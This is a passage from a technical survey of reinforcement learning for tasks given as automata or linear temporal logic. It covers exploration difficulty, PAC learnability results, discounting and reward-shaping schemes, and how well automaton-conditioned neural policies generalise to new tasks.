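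The PAC guarantee carries over only if all states in a bucket are close together and the environment changes smoothly between them. SimHash doesn't ensure this. In its standard form, it compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths, so two states far apart on the same ray from the origin always share a bucket, however many hash functions the designer adds. The number of buckets needed to keep states close together also tends to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Sharing experience across automaton states doesn't prevent this growth, because it avoids relearning the environment for each automaton state but doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to learn it once.

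## Exploration when reward comes only after many automaton steps

Sharing experience across automaton states reduces the number of times an agent has to try each move, but the agent must still reach the place where the move is possible. This causes little trouble in the task "A, then B, then C" on the open grid, because the agent can wander onto C at any time and learn from a counterfactual update what reaching C is worth after A and B. Now suppose each site is in its own room, visiting A unlocks B's room, and visiting B unlocks C's. The doors are part of the environment state, so until the agent has visited A and B, it has no experience of C's room to share with any automaton state.

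### Finishing by accident

Suppose a task has n subgoals and an episode has one segment for each. An agent acting at random meets the next subgoal with probability p in each segment, and a single miss means the episode fails. The agent finishes the task with probability p^n. For p = 0.1 and n = 5, this is one episode in 100,000, and the agent needs about 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the reward at least once. With ten subgoals, it finishes the task in one episode in ten billion.

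This calculation assumes that the segments are independent and equally hard. If B is close to A, an agent that has just reached A is more likely to find B, so the true probability is higher than p^n. It is also higher if the agent can retry after a miss. It can be lower if reaching A leaves the agent far from B.

The calculation also assumes that the agent learns nothing from partial success. If the agent could instead repeat a subgoal reliably after finding it once, for example because it got a reward for each one, it would miss each new subgoal nine times on average. It would then need an average of 46 episodes to complete all five, instead of 100,000.

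A learner that explores systematically doesn't face the factor p^n either. R-Max and QR-Max plan routes to whatever they haven't yet tried, including late automaton states, and their sample complexity bounds grow polynomially with the number of product states. But both algorithms depend on counting visits, which is hard in large or continuous environments. Agents there often explore by adding random noise to their actions, which makes rewards at the end of a long sequence very hard to find.

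### A slip that decides everything

For tasks over infinite traces, even systematic exploration has no general guarantee. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, illustrate the problem with two states, s0 and s1. The task is to stay in s0 forever. Action a always keeps the agent in s0. Action b usually does too, but it leads to s1 with a small probability p.

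If p is zero, both actions succeed with certainty. If p is one in a million, an agent that always takes b will eventually slip, so it satisfies the task with probability zero, while action a still succeeds with certainty. An arbitrarily small change in one transition probability can therefore reduce a policy's chance of success from one to zero. After a million tries of b, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never seen a slip. It can't choose a just to be safe, because a could be the slippery action in another environment.

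Discounted reward doesn't have this problem. With a reward of 1 for every step in s0 and a discount factor of 0.9, always taking a has value 10 and always taking b has value about 9.9999. A learner that chooses b instead of a loses almost nothing, so it doesn't need to find out which action slips.

### Which formulas a learner can guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this problem affects almost all of LTL. They call a formula finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H labels of any trace decide whether the trace satisfies it. "A holds now and at the next step" is finitary. "Eventually A" is not, because A may first occur after any number of steps, and neither is "always A", because a violation may too. They show that an LTL formula has a PAC learning algorithm that works in every environment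 if and only if the formula is finitary.

The proof for "eventually h" uses two environments that both start in a state g. In the first, action a1 leads to h with probability p, action a2 leads to a dead end with probability p, and the agent otherwise stays in g. The second environment swaps the two actions. In each environment, the best policy always takes the action that can lead to h, and it succeeds with probability 1.

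Until the agent has seen an exit from g, the two environments look identical. Whatever policy the learner chooses, it can be near-optimal in only one of them, so in at least one environment it is wrong at least half the time. The probability of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N. To keep the probability of failure below δ in both environments, the learner therefore needs (1 − p)^N / 2 ≤ δ, which gives

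N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is 22 samples if p = 0.1, about 2,300 if p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The numbers of states and actions stay the same as p shrinks, so no bound that depends only on those numbers, ε and δ can hold. The result applies even to a learner that can sample any state and action without having to reach that state first.

To extend the proof to other formulas, Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula has a repeating pattern of labels that never settles the outcome. For "always A", the pattern is A at every step. Repeating it forever satisfies the formula, but a violation can follow any finite number of repetitions. The two environments keep the agent in such a pattern until a rare exit, with one action leading to success and the other to failure.

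For the other direction, the learner forms the product of the MDP and an automaton for the finitary formula. The outcome is settled after H steps, so this is an ordinary finite-horizon problem, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published learning algorithms for LTL on the task "eventually h", lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001. The estimated number of samples each algorithm needed to find a policy within 0.1 of optimal in 90% of runs rose steeply as p fell. An agent that doesn't know p therefore can't tell when it has collected enough samples.

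In concurrent work, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for safety formulas, which require that something bad never happens. Their result covers fewer formulas, but the PAC-MDP definition allows the bound on the number of mistakes to be any function of |S|, |A|, the length of the formula, ε and δ, even a doubly exponential one. No such function works, because the number of samples depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know.

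This hardness comes from the objective and the unknown dynamics, not from the size of the automaton. "Eventually h" needs an automaton with only two states, and it has no PAC guarantee. "Visit all ten sites within 500 steps" needs more than 1,000 states, and it does have one, because it is finitary. (The definition used by Yang and colleagues lets the constants in the bound depend on the formula, so a large automaton can make the guarantee useless in practice without affecting the theorem.)

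### What an extra time scale buys

The impossibility results assume that the agent knows nothing about the transition probabilities. Perez and colleagues show that PAC learning becomes possible if the agent knows how quickly the environment's long-run behaviour becomes apparent.

A policy that depends only on the current product state eventually leads the agent into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The policy's ε-recurrence time T is the number of steps the agent needs to visit every state of some such set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all these policies. In the two-state example with ε = 0.05, always taking b gives a recurrence time of about 3,000 steps for p = 0.001 and about 3 million for p = 0.000001. Knowing T therefore gives a learner information about p that it lacks in the impossibility results.

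Their algorithm, ω-PAC, adapts R-Max to infinite traces:

1. It treats every state-action pair with fewer than k visits as a sure way to satisfy the task.
2. It computes the best policy in this optimistic model.
3. It follows the policy for T steps from the start state and updates the counts.
4. It stops once every pair that matters within T steps has k visits.

The threshold k makes each estimated transition probability accurate to within ε divided by T and by the number of product states. With high probability, the final policy is then within 6ε of optimal. The number of steps at which the current policy is more than 9ε worse than optimal is at most of order

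(|S||Q|)³ |A| T³ / ε⁴

for a deterministic automaton, leaving out logarithms. The automaton affects this bound polynomially, although for the ten-site tour the factor |Q|³ is still about a billion. Rare events matter at least as much. Lowering p from 0.001 to 0.000001 in the two-state example makes T a thousand times larger and the bound a billion times larger.

In practice, someone has to supply T or an upper bound on it. Perez and colleagues derive an upper bound from the smallest positive transition probability, but this bound grows exponentially with the number of states. In one of their experiments, the agent has to visit two cells of a small grid infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product has 12 states and T is 19. Each move has a 20% chance of leaving the agent in place, and with 0.2 as the smallest probability, the formula gives an upper bound of more than 20 billion.

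Even with the right T, the formula for k requires about 71 million visits to each of the 48 state-action pairs in this grid. The program took about 40 minutes, and every reported run ended with an optimal policy. In a second test, on a chain of states with increasingly rare exits, far smaller values of k were typically enough.

Other algorithms require different prior information. Perez and colleagues cite one by Fu and Topcu that requires the set of possible transitions but not their probabilities, and one by Brázdil and colleagues that requires the smallest positive transition probability. Adding a deadline also restores the guarantee by making the task finitary, but it changes the task and adds a step counter to the automaton.

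### Discounting visits to accepting states

Many LTL learners replace the original objective with a discounted one. They form the product with a Büchi automaton and give a reward at each visit to an accepting state.

With ordinary discounting, rewarding every visit to an accepting state can favour the wrong policy. In an example from *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023), action A always satisfies the task by leading to a loop that reaches an accepting state every second step. Action B leads to a loop that is accepting at every step with probability α, and to a dead end otherwise. With α = 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.9, A has value 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 and B has value 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The learner therefore chooses B, which earns rewards more often when it succeeds but fails 10% of the time.

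By Voloshin and colleagues' formula, this happens only if the discount factor γ is above 1/α − 1, which is about 0.11 here, although they write that it happens for every discount factor when α is between 1/2 and 1. A discount factor below that threshold would fix this example, but the agent would then ignore almost everything more than a few steps ahead.

Their solution, eventual discounting, applies the discount factor only at accepting states. The time between visits then costs nothing, so A is worth 10 and B is worth 9, and the learner chooses A. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's probability of success falls short of the best possible by at most

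2 log(1/γ) · O,

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, in runs that eventually fail. A policy that earns many rewards before failing looks deceptively good, so a larger O requires a discount factor closer to 1. If O is 10, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 takes a discount factor of about 0.9995. The learner then has to take roughly the next 2,000 accepting visits into account, and these can be hundreds of steps apart.

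O also depends on the unknown dynamics. In the two-state example, an agent that always takes b spends 1/p steps in s0 before it fails, each of which counts as an accepting visit. If p is one in a million, the same guarantee requires a discount factor within five billionths of 1. If the agent can also take b with an arbitrarily small probability at each step, O is unlimited and the bound gives no guarantee.

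Alur and colleagues describe the same dependence in two other schemes. One uses separate discount factors for accepting and other states, and the other ends the run with a small probability after each accepting visit. Both give the right policy if their parameter is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the transition probabilities. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) says that such schemes match LTL only in a limit that their parameters cannot reach. A PAC guarantee for the discounted objective at a fixed setting therefore does not extend to the original task.

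Adding memory to an ordinary discounted reward can't guarantee that its best policy is also optimal for the task. Alur and colleagues construct a four-state environment for the task "eventually b" and show that, for any discounted reward machine, there are transition probabilities under which the machine's best policy is not optimal for the task. Their proof doesn't rely on the machine being finite, so it also covers rewards that depend on the full history.

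Eventual discounting makes exploration harder in one respect, because the agent gets no reward before its first accepting visit and no penalty for delay. Until that visit, it cannot use reward to tell better behavior from worse.

### Rewards for progress through the automaton

The automaton shows how far the agent has come, and reward shaping uses this to provide earlier feedback. Each automaton state gets a number φ(q), called its potential, and every transition earns an extra reward of

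γφ(q') − φ(q).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form doesn't change which policies are optimal. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the discounted sum of the extra rewards depends only on where the agent starts and ends. In a task of fixed length, the result also requires the potential to be set to zero at the end.

Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, derive the potentials from the automaton. States that need fewer transitions to reach acceptance get higher potentials. For a robot that has to make sure its patient eats lunch before taking medication, the potentials are 0 at the start, 50 after lunch and 100 after the medication.

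The experiments tested shaping on planners that already know the transition probabilities. In one set of problems, a student earns a reward only after passing every course, taking each course's prerequisites first. The planners were versions of PROST, which samples possible futures, and a basic version of UCT, the search method behind PROST. The table shows how many of 30 runs earned the reward.

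| Planner | 3 years, 3 courses each | 4 years, 2 each | 4 years, 3 each | 4 years, 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROST, 2011 competition version | 27 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| PROST, 2014 competition version | 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic UCT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both PROST versions with shaping | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Basic UCT with shaping | 29 | 30 | 29 | 30 |

No planner completed the 16-course problem without shaping, because the reward lay further ahead than the planner could search. Once shaping was added, basic UCT completed it with only three steps of lookahead.

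In another test, the agent fought fires on a 3 × 3 grid and earned 100 for each cell that never burned for more than two turns in a row. Doing nothing earned 263 on average. Basic UCT earned 423 without shaping and 527 with it. The PROST versions ran out of memory without shaping and earned between 617 and 637 with it. These results show that shaping helps planners with limited lookahead, but they don't measure how many samples it would save a learner.

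### When the short path is blocked

Distance in the automaton is measured in labels, regardless of how hard they are to produce in the environment. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by lift or by stairs. The lift route needs two labels, "lift" and "office". The stairs route needs four: "stairs", "first landing", "second landing" and "office". The lift is broken and the robot cannot switch routes once it has chosen, so if it enters the lift it never reaches the office.

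Suppose the potential is 3 minus the number of labels still needed, with no discounting. The potential is then 1 at the start, 2 in the lift and 0 on the stairs. Shaping therefore gives the robot a bonus of 1 for entering the lift, which is a dead end, and a penalty of 1 for taking the stairs, which are the only route that works.

Taking the stairs is still optimal. At the end of the episode, the robot loses reward equal to the potential of its final state, which is 2 in the lift and 3 after a delivery. The shaping rewards add up to −1 on either route, so the routes differ in total reward only by the real reward for delivery. But the robot gets the misleading bonus immediately and the correction only at the end, so it may choose the lift many times before its value estimates reflect the correction. Learning can then take longer than without shaping.

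Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the initial value estimates. Shaping therefore works like a guess about which states are promising. The guess is good if all transitions in the automaton are about equally easy to make, and poor if the environment blocks some of them.

### Replaying experience and directing exploration

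Voloshin and colleagues extend counterfactual updates to LTL. Their method replays each real trajectory as if the automaton had been in other states, including states reached through a limit-deterministic automaton's optional jumps. Like CRM, it needs a known automaton and an off-policy learner, and it can't lead the agent to events the agent has never encountered.

*Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) uses the automaton to guide the agent's behaviour. Its method, DRL², is a form of shaping whose potentials change as the agent gathers experience. DRL² initially assumes that the agent can move from each automaton state to any of its successors with equal probability in a single step. It calculates the value of every automaton state from these probabilities under eventual discounting, and uses the values as potentials.

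The initial assumption is deliberately optimistic. If the method used only observed transitions, every value would be zero until the agent first reached an accepting state, so shaping would have no effect when the agent needs it most. DRL² treats the assumption as imaginary observations, with 1,000 per automaton state in the gridworld experiments and 100,000 in the continuous ones. Real observations gradually outweigh them.

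This corrects some misleading potentials but not all. If the parcel task also forbids the robot from entering a restricted area, the automaton gains a failure state. From the lift, DRL² initially treats staying put, reaching the office and failing as equally likely. After the robot spends 10,000 steps in the broken lift, the estimated probability of staying put rises from 33% to 94%, but reaching the office and failing remain equally likely. Since eventual discounting ignores delays, the estimated chance of reaching the office before failing is still 50%. If the lift had instead led to the restricted area 1,000 times, that estimate would have fallen to 20%. By these formulas, DRL² learns to avoid routes that end in failure, but not routes where the robot gets stuck.

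The guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies has a similar gap. Bagatella and colleagues prove it for policies under which the accumulated discount shrinks to zero, which requires the agent to keep reaching accepting states. If an agent stays in a non-accepting state forever, no discount applies there, so it keeps any bonus it received for reaching that state.

The experiments compared DRL² with the replay method of Voloshin and colleagues, a bonus for rarely visited automaton states, and the same learning algorithm on its own. The gridworld agents used Q-learning on three kinds of tasks: following a corridor without leaving it, visiting zones in order, and repeating such a sequence forever while avoiding the centre of the room. Bagatella and colleagues made the tasks harder by lengthening the corridor or by increasing the number and size of the zones.

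DRL² learned more efficiently than the alternatives on the harder versions. It penalised the agent from the start for leaving the corridor, whereas the visit-based bonus could discourage this only after many failures. Replay let the agent learn from failed attempts but didn't steer it away from the forbidden area.

The continuous experiments used a robot arm, a four-legged robot and HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. Tasks included lining up three cubes, crossing a narrow corridor and doing front flips indefinitely. The results were much noisier. DRL² was about as good as the stronger alternatives on the simpler tasks and probably better on those that needed more exploration. Replay was less effective than in the gridworld. Bagatella and colleagues point out that replay can create combinations of environment and automaton states that could never occur, and a neural network may generalise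 from these to real ones.

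## Generalisation to automaton states and tasks not seen in training

Shared counts and counterfactual updates let a learner reuse experience across automaton states within the same task. When the task changes, a learner with a model of the environment, such as QR-Max, can keep its transition estimates and plan again with the new automaton. A neural network policy maps an observation and a description of the automaton state directly to an action, without such a model, so it can handle a new task only if the new description resembles those it was trained on. What the policy can transfer therefore depends on how the designer encodes the automaton state.

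### The same subtask under different numbers

The simplest encoding of the current automaton state is a one-hot index, a list of zeros with a single 1 in that state's position. The tasks "A, then B, then C" and "D, then E, then B, then C" share their last two steps.

| What remains | State in the A-B-C automaton | State in the D-E-B-C automaton |
|---|---|---|
| D, E, B, C | none | q0 |
| E, B, C | none | q1 |
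| A, B, C | q0 | none |
| B, C | q1 | q2 |
| C | q2 | q3 |
| nothing | q3 | q4 |

Suppose an agent has learned to visit A, B and C in order, and its new task is to visit D, E, B and C in order. In q0 it goes to A instead of D. In q2 it should go to B and then C, which it already knows how to do, but it goes straight to C because only C was left in q2 during training. The input has no position for q4. Training on both tasks doesn't help if the state's index is the agent's only information about the task, because in q1 it should go to B in some episodes and E in others, and it can't tell which.

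*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the state numbers are arbitrary. The translation tool assigns them, and another tool could number the same states differently. State q1 of the first automaton and state q2 of the second have different numbers but are equivalent by the Myhill–Nerode test. A useful encoding should map equivalent states to the same input, and states that call for similar behaviour to similar inputs.

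### The remaining formula

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the network the formula itself. After each step, a program rewrites the formula to express what remains to be done, as some planners do, and simplifies it. In the example, both tasks become F(B ∧ F C) once only B and C are left, so the network receives the same input for both and chooses the same action. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false.

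A graph neural network turns the formula into a vector. Each operator and each event in the formula is a node with its own vector. In every round, each node combines its vector with those of the subformulas directly below it, and after a fixed number of rounds the top node's vector represents the whole formula. Nodes further below the top than the number of rounds can't affect this vector, so two formulas that differ only below that depth get the same one.

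Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy based on the environment state and the remaining formula can do as well as any history-dependent policy, for every formula in the training set. The pairs of environment state and remaining formula form one product MDP for all tasks. One of the paper's task sets has more than 5 × 10^39 formulas, so an agent can visit only a tiny fraction of the product. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will generalise to the rest.

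The experiments used LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid where 12 letters each appear twice, in new random positions every episode. "Ordered" tasks consist of several letter sequences that the agent can work on in parallel. "Avoidance" tasks also specify letters that the agent must not touch at each stage. The table shows the average total reward. Where the test tasks exceed the largest training value, that value is given in brackets.

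| Network input | Avoidance, as trained | Depth 6 (3) | 3 in parallel (2) | Ordered, as trained | Depth 15 (5) | 12 in parallel (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining formula, graph network | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Remaining formula, recurrent network | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Original formula, recurrent network | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
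| Effect of each letter on the formula | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Total reward is the success rate minus the failure rate, so 0.64 means the agent succeeded in 64% to 82% of episodes. Rewriting the formula helped in every column. The choice of network mattered mainly for deeper formulas. A recurrent network, which reads the formula symbol by symbol, did badly on long sequences, while the graph network's total reward hardly fell.

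The graph network in the table was first pretrained in a single-state environment, where the agent chooses which one letter is true at each step. This teaches the meaning of the operators without requiring the agent to navigate. Pretraining made learning in LetterWorld faster but improved the final results only slightly.

LTL2Action can't learn tasks such as "visit A infinitely often". That formula stays the same after every step and never becomes true, so the agent never earns a reward. The network also has a separate code for each letter, and it doesn't learn to use the code for a letter that never occurs in training.

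### The automaton as a graph

*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the network the automaton as a graph. Each state and each transition is a node, and each transition node lists the labels that trigger it. Information flows backwards along the transitions towards the start state, so that state's vector reflects the routes to acceptance.

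After each step, the program makes the current state the new start state and minimises the automaton. Since the graph network does not use state names, the automata for A-B-C and D-E-B-C give it the same input once only B and C are left.

When a task has several requirements, the method keeps a separate automaton for each and joins them at an "and" node. The tour of ten sites in any order then needs ten automata with two states each, instead of one with 1,024. The method can also handle "an even number of visits to A", which LTL can't express, but it can't handle tasks over infinite traces.

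The encoder learns from random automata in a one-state environment like the one used for LTL2Action. Each automaton starts as a chain of steps with labels to reach and labels to avoid. The generator then changes some transitions at random and minimises the result. Training tasks combine at most five automata, each with at most ten states. In the one-state environment, the encoder succeeded on roughly 90% or more of tasks in every class tested, including combinations of ten automata. This measures generalisation over tasks alone, because a one-state environment requires no navigation.

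In LetterWorld, policies without this pretraining barely learned the random tasks, while those with a pretrained encoder completed over 95% of them. Yalcinkaya and colleagues also trained a policy only on single-stage tasks, up to five at a time, and it completed 90% of tasks from the full random distribution. Multi-stage tasks were new only to the policy, because the encoder had been pretrained on multi-stage automata. The result therefore shows that the policy and encoder can learn separately, but it is weaker evidence that the whole system generalises from one stage to many.

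A theoretical follow-up, *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shows that automata-conditioned policies can be learned with a PAC guarantee and describes embeddings that preserve optimal behaviour. The impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues still applies to "eventually h", so any such guarantee must rely on discounting, a deadline or some other restriction.

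### Sequences of labels that lead to acceptance

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) gives the network a plan extracted from the automaton. The agent trains on random sequences of steps instead of formulas. Each step has a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid, and the agent earns a reward for completing the sequence.

For a new formula, the method works as follows:

1. It builds a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton for the whole formula.
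2. It lists every path from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state.
3. It converts each path into a sequence. The labels to reach move the automaton along the path, and the labels to avoid move it anywhere else.
4. It picks the sequence with the highest estimated value from the current environment state.
5. The policy follows this sequence until the automaton state changes, and the method then chooses again.

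DeepLTL can handle infinite tasks because the sequences can include a repeating cycle. In the example, the remaining sequence is "reach B, then reach C" in both automata.

The avoid sets can be too strict. In the tour of ten sites, a path that starts with A has the other nine sites in its avoid set, although visiting one of them early does no harm. DeepLTL therefore drops a label from the avoid set unless that label would lower the estimated value by more than a threshold. The policy also receives only one path at a time. If the agent has chosen to visit A first and then slips to a cell next to B, it still goes to A, because the automaton state hasn't changed.

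In LetterWorld, training sequences had at most three steps. The table shows success rates on longer tasks. GCRL-LTL is a 2023 method by Qiu, Mao and Zhu that gives the network one event to reach at a time.

| Test task | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 letters in order | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| 6 letters in order, avoiding another letter each time | 95% | 62% | 13% |

The 13% is hard to reconcile with the reward of 0.99 that Vaezipoor and colleagues report for LTL2Action on avoidance tasks of depth six. The two papers sampled test tasks differently and trained the method separately, so the encoding may explain little of the gap.

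DeepLTL also did well on tasks with larger automata. On two tasks with 15 and 19 automaton states, it succeeded 92% and 94% of the time, compared with 65% and 66% for the graph embeddings of Yalcinkaya and colleagues. Those embeddings had been pretrained on automata with at most ten states, and their success rates had a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points across training runs. On tasks with four to eight states, the two methods had similar success rates, but DeepLTL needed about a third fewer steps.

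Jackermeier and Abate also tested DeepLTL on a formula whose automaton has 656 states, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The agent can satisfy this formula in two stages, by reaching k without touching h and then reaching l without touching b, d or j. This sequence is shorter than the longest ones used in training. DeepLTL succeeded 82% of the time on "avoid a, b, c, d and e until f, then reach g", which needs only about four automaton states. The number of automaton states is therefore a poor measure of how hard a task is for a policy that only has to follow one path.

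### When several events happen at once

DeepLTL learns a separate code for every label, so ten events can require 1,024 codes. The code for "A and B" has no built-in connection to the codes for "A" and "B". One-hot indices of automaton states have the same problem.

StructLTL, the method in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), replaces each set of labels with the shortest equivalent Boolean formula. If the events are a, b, c and d, and the automaton advances on the labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}, the network receives "a and not c" instead of four unrelated codes. The code for this formula is built from the codes for its events, so the network can recombine what it has learned about each event.

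A test of generalisation to unseen tasks used a simulated warehouse, where an agent moves crates and vases between regions. Training tasks combined at most two conditions and test tasks combined three. Depending on the task, StructLTL succeeded on 77% to 97% of attempts and DeepLTL on 4% to 78%.

*PlatoLTL* (2026) treats each event as a general statement with parameters, such as "within distance r of point x", so that what the network learns about the statement applies to all events of that form. It distinguishes generalising to new parameters from generalising to new formula structures, and counts only the second as multi-task learning.

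### What longer test formulas measure

A network can succeed on formulas longer than those in training without using the whole formula. On an open grid, a policy trained on sequences of up to three letters can finish a 12-letter sequence by using only the next letter at each step. GCRL-LTL did this 93% of the time, and in LTL2Action's tests, an agent that was given only each letter's immediate effect on the formula scored 0.94 at depth 15.

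Lower success on longer formulas doesn't prove that the encoding has failed, because the chance of failure accumulates over stages. A policy that completes each stage with probability 0.99 finishes a 12-stage task only 89% of the time.

A better test is a task in which a later step changes the best way to do the current one. Vaezipoor and colleagues built two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. Each task is to reach blue and then a specified second colour, red or green. A "myopic" policy, which considers only the next step, succeeds half the time, while LTL2Action learned to choose the right room.

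Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues used a larger version in which a robot moves between coloured zones, and entering a purple zone makes all green zones disappear. They tested GenZ-LTL, from *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), which gives the network only the next labels to reach and avoid, and removes irrelevant parts of the observation with a hand-designed rule. On five ordinary tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded 92% to 100% of the time and usually finished faster than StructLTL. On three tasks that required looking ahead, its success rate was 49% to 65%, compared with 92% to 94% for StructLTL, 78% to 89% for DeepLTL and 28% to 35% for LTL2Action.

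So giving the network the full task doesn't ensure that it learns to use that information. LTL2Action receives the whole remaining task, yet here it did worse than a method that receives only the next step.

### New tasks and new environment states

Most of these success rates combine generalisation to new tasks with generalisation to new layouts, and a single rate doesn't measure either one separately. There are about 10^34 ways to place the letters in LetterWorld, so nearly every test episode has both a new task and a new layout. In the LTL2Action tests, layouts came from the same distribution in every column, so the drop from 0.97 to 0.64 must come from the larger tasks.

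The experiments also cover a narrow range of environments, with the same grid size, move effects and letters throughout. Transfer in QR-Max has a firmer basis, because the environment's dynamics don't depend on the task. A network may wrongly treat two formulas as similar, and the network experiments show only how often this happens on the sampled tasks.

All the methods in these comparisons also need a labelling function. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) studies transfer to new tasks without one, and identifies a single earlier method that attempts this.

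### Whether the blowup disappears

The methods differ in how much of the automaton they build for a new task. The table shows this for the tour of ten sites in any order. SemLTL is the method of Abate and colleagues.

| Method | Network input for the tour | Full automaton at test time? | Infinite tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot index | one of 1,024 positions | yes | yes |
| LTL2Action | formula with up to ten parts | no | no |
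| Graph embeddings | ten automata with two states each | only the ten small ones | no |
| DeepLTL, StructLTL | one sequence of ten steps | yes, and all accepting paths | yes |
| GenZ-LTL | the next site | usually | yes |
| SemLTL | two formulas for the current state | no, only the states reached | yes |

DeepLTL and StructLTL may have to search many more paths than the automaton has states. The tour's automaton has 1,024 states but 10! = 3,628,800 paths, one for each order of the sites. The network's input is short only because the program has already listed and ranked the alternatives. Jackermeier and Abate also acknowledge that DeepLTL can't handle formulas whose automata are too large to build.

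LTL2Action avoids building the full automaton by rewriting a single formula as the agent moves. For a task with twelve parallel sequences of five letters, that automaton can need up to 6^12 states, about 2.2 billion. The agent passes through at most 61 of them in any one episode, because each change of state completes at least one of the 60 letters. It earned a reward of 0.99 on tasks with up to 12 parallel sequences.

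SemLTL extends this approach to infinite tasks. It labels each automaton state with two formulas and constructs a state only when the agent reaches it. The first formula records what remains to be done. For a recurring goal such as "visit A infinitely often", the first formula never changes, so the second tracks the current round. When the agent visits A, the second formula becomes true, the program counts an accepting visit and the formula resets. Abate and colleagues report that SemLTL can handle complex tasks on which earlier methods fail.

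No encoding can remove distinctions that the task requires. The warehouse task with n-bit crate codes needs 2^n bits of memory under any encoding, so the remaining formula must grow exponentially with n in the worst case. The graph embeddings of Yalcinkaya and colleagues each have 32 numbers. If each number has 32 bits, an embedding could in principle store the 1,024 bits needed for ten-bit codes, but not the 2,048 needed for eleven-bit codes.

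For the tour, the state is easy to store, but the network also has to learn a good route for every combination of position and remaining sites from a small sample of those combinations. None of the experiments bounds how many samples that takes. DeepLTL and its baselines each trained for 15 million steps.

Larger event vocabularies also cause difficulties. Jackermeier and Abate varied the number of coloured regions from 8 to 20, and both DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL generally did worse with more regions. In some training runs, the policy never learned to reach a particular region, so it failed every task that required that region. With 20 regions, failing to learn one would affect 15% of tasks that require three different regions chosen at random.

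In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) reimplemented six methods in a common framework to remove differences in code, tasks and evaluation. They found that general methods that can look ahead perform worse as the number of events grows. The methods that handle many events better are myopic and depend on rules written for a particular environment.

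## Splitting the task into smaller automata or skills

The automaton for visiting ten sites in any order has 1,024 states because it combines ten two-state automata, each recording whether the agent has visited one site. A designer can keep the ten automata separate or train a separate policy for each part of the task. Either choice shortens the task's description. It may also make the task easier to learn, depending on what the agent stores and how much the parts of the task interfere with each other.

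### A vector of small automata

The memory of ten two-state automata running side by side is a vector of ten bits. The equivalence theorem still holds because the proof by Brafman and colleagues allows several automata.

A table gains nothing from this. Q-learning still needs 102,400 rows, and CRM still makes 1,024 updates per step.

A neural network can gain a lot from receiving the automaton state as ten bits, one per site, instead of as a one-hot index. If its first layer has 256 units, the bits need 2,560 weights there, while the index needs 262,144. The weights for each position of the index are also updated only when the agent is in that exact state, while the weights for the bit "has visited A" are updated in all 512 states where the agent has visited A. The network can therefore apply what it has learned to sets of sites it has never encountered.

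The split also helps an agent that has to learn the automaton's transitions. QR-Max has to observe 102,400 combinations of automaton state and cell. With separate counters for each small automaton, there are 10 × 2 × 100 = 2,000 combinations, and every step provides an observation for all ten automata. This reduction applies only to the transitions, because the reward for finishing the tour still depends on the states of all ten automata.

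Sometimes the values split up as well. Suppose two robots work in separate rooms of 100 cells, each with its own four-state automaton, and the total reward is the sum of what they earn. Neither robot affects the other, so the best joint value is the sum of their separate best values. The designer can store 400 values per robot instead of 160,000 for all combinations.

A single agent with several goals is different, because it can't walk towards all of them at once. Suppose three corridors meet at a junction, with a wall on the fourth side and an unvisited site three moves along each corridor. The first visit to each site earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If there were only one site, a step towards it would be worth 0.81, a step into another corridor 0.66 and a step into the wall 0.73. Adding these values for all three sites gives 2.12 for entering any corridor and 2.19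 for walking into the wall, so an agent that chooses the action with the highest sum will walk into the wall forever. The agent can obtain each separate value only by heading straight for that site from the next step on, and it can do so for only one site.

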